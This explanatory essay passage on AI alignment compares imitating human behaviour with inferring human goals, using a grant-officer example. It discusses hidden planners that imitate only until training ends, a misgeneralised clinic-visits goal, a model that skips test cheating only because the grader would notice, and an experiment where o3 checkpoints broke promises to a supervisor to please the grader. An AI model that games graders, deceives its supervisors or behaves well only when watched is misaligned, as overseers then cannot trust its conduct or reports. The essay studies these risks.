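In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue against a more extreme worry, that an AI trained to imitate humans would take total control of humanity and let everyone die. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes the AI toward imitating humans well.

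Krueger (2019) argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a system trained to imitate human decisions will probably learn to plan, because people make decisions by planning. Such a system might pursue a person's goals far more ruthlessly than the person would. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan in a limited and somewhat lazy way, and that a good imitator would learn this too, since perfect planning would fit the data badly. That seems right for a fully trained imitator, but a network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits, and it could be dangerous in between.

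A network might also contain a planner that has its own goals and imitates people only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter argue that during training, such a planner would have nothing useful to do except approve the imitation. That takes no planning, so further training would probably remove the planner. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

Their case is fairly convincing for a system that imitates people closely and has had no other training. It doesn't apply to Christiano's example, in which the robot can't imitate people closely. It also covers only the risk of extinction, and a faithful copy of a dishonest grant officer would still steal from the foundation.

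### The case for copying what people want

Even a perfect record of the officer's behavior gives no direct guidance on situations the officer never faced, such as having to consider a vaccine or a budget a hundred times larger. A system with the officer's goal could compare the new options by lives saved. It could also correct the officer's mistakes, such as an arithmetic error, which a system that only copied the officer's behavior might repeat.

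But the system would keep the faults in the officer's goal. If the officer cared less about children in remote districts, the system might extend that indifference to countries the officer never thought about.

A system that infers the wrong goal could do more damage than one that only copies the officer's behavior, and the damage can grow with the system's planning ability. Suppose the system infers that the officer wanted as many clinic visits as possible, because visits and lives saved always rose together in the old files. If it plans well, it would look for whatever produces the most visits, and might fund a program that calls healthy people back every week. A system that only copied the officer would probably fund another clinic.

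Christiano still thinks it is sensible to maximize something when exact copying is impossible, such as an inferred reward or a person's rating of how well the machine reproduced the intended behavior. He also wants to find ways to repair direct imitation, because maximization has its own problems.

### Goals that nobody demonstrated

Most chatbots have learned both from human examples and, through reinforcement learning, from the scores of a grader, often an automated one. A model could come to pursue high scores for their own sake, or as a means to something else, although no demonstrator had that aim.

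*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could cheat on a coding task by writing in the answers the tests expect. It doesn't, but only because it reasons that the grader would notice. Its behavior is exactly what the developers want. The model resembles a grant officer who funds clinics to please the board, a motive that can be tested by changing what the board likes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did much the same with OpenAI's o3 model. They used versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and tested each in three steps:

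1. They made two copies of the model.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other copy they reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They used fine-tuning because a model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognize them as a test. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

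| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could be very honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. They weren't simply becoming more obedient to everyone, because their response to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little.

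This is strong evidence that later training can change whom a model tries to satisfy, but it doesn't show that the aim belongs to the network rather than to a character. Pretraining text describes many students who write whatever the examiner wants, and reinforcement learning may have made the Assistant more like them.

The effect also isn't universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. The amount or variety of training may matter. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes this kind of reasoning more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make such traits more common.

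A foundation that fine-tunes a commercial chatbot may therefore be starting with a model that already tries to please its graders, and training on 200 grant decisions may not remove that tendency. The foundation could check with the same method, training one copy of the fine-tuned model on documents in which the people evaluating grant recommendations prefer clinics, and another on documents in which they prefer nets. If each copy then recommended what its evaluators preferred, regardless of the cost per life saved, the model would be acting more to please its evaluators than as the officer would.
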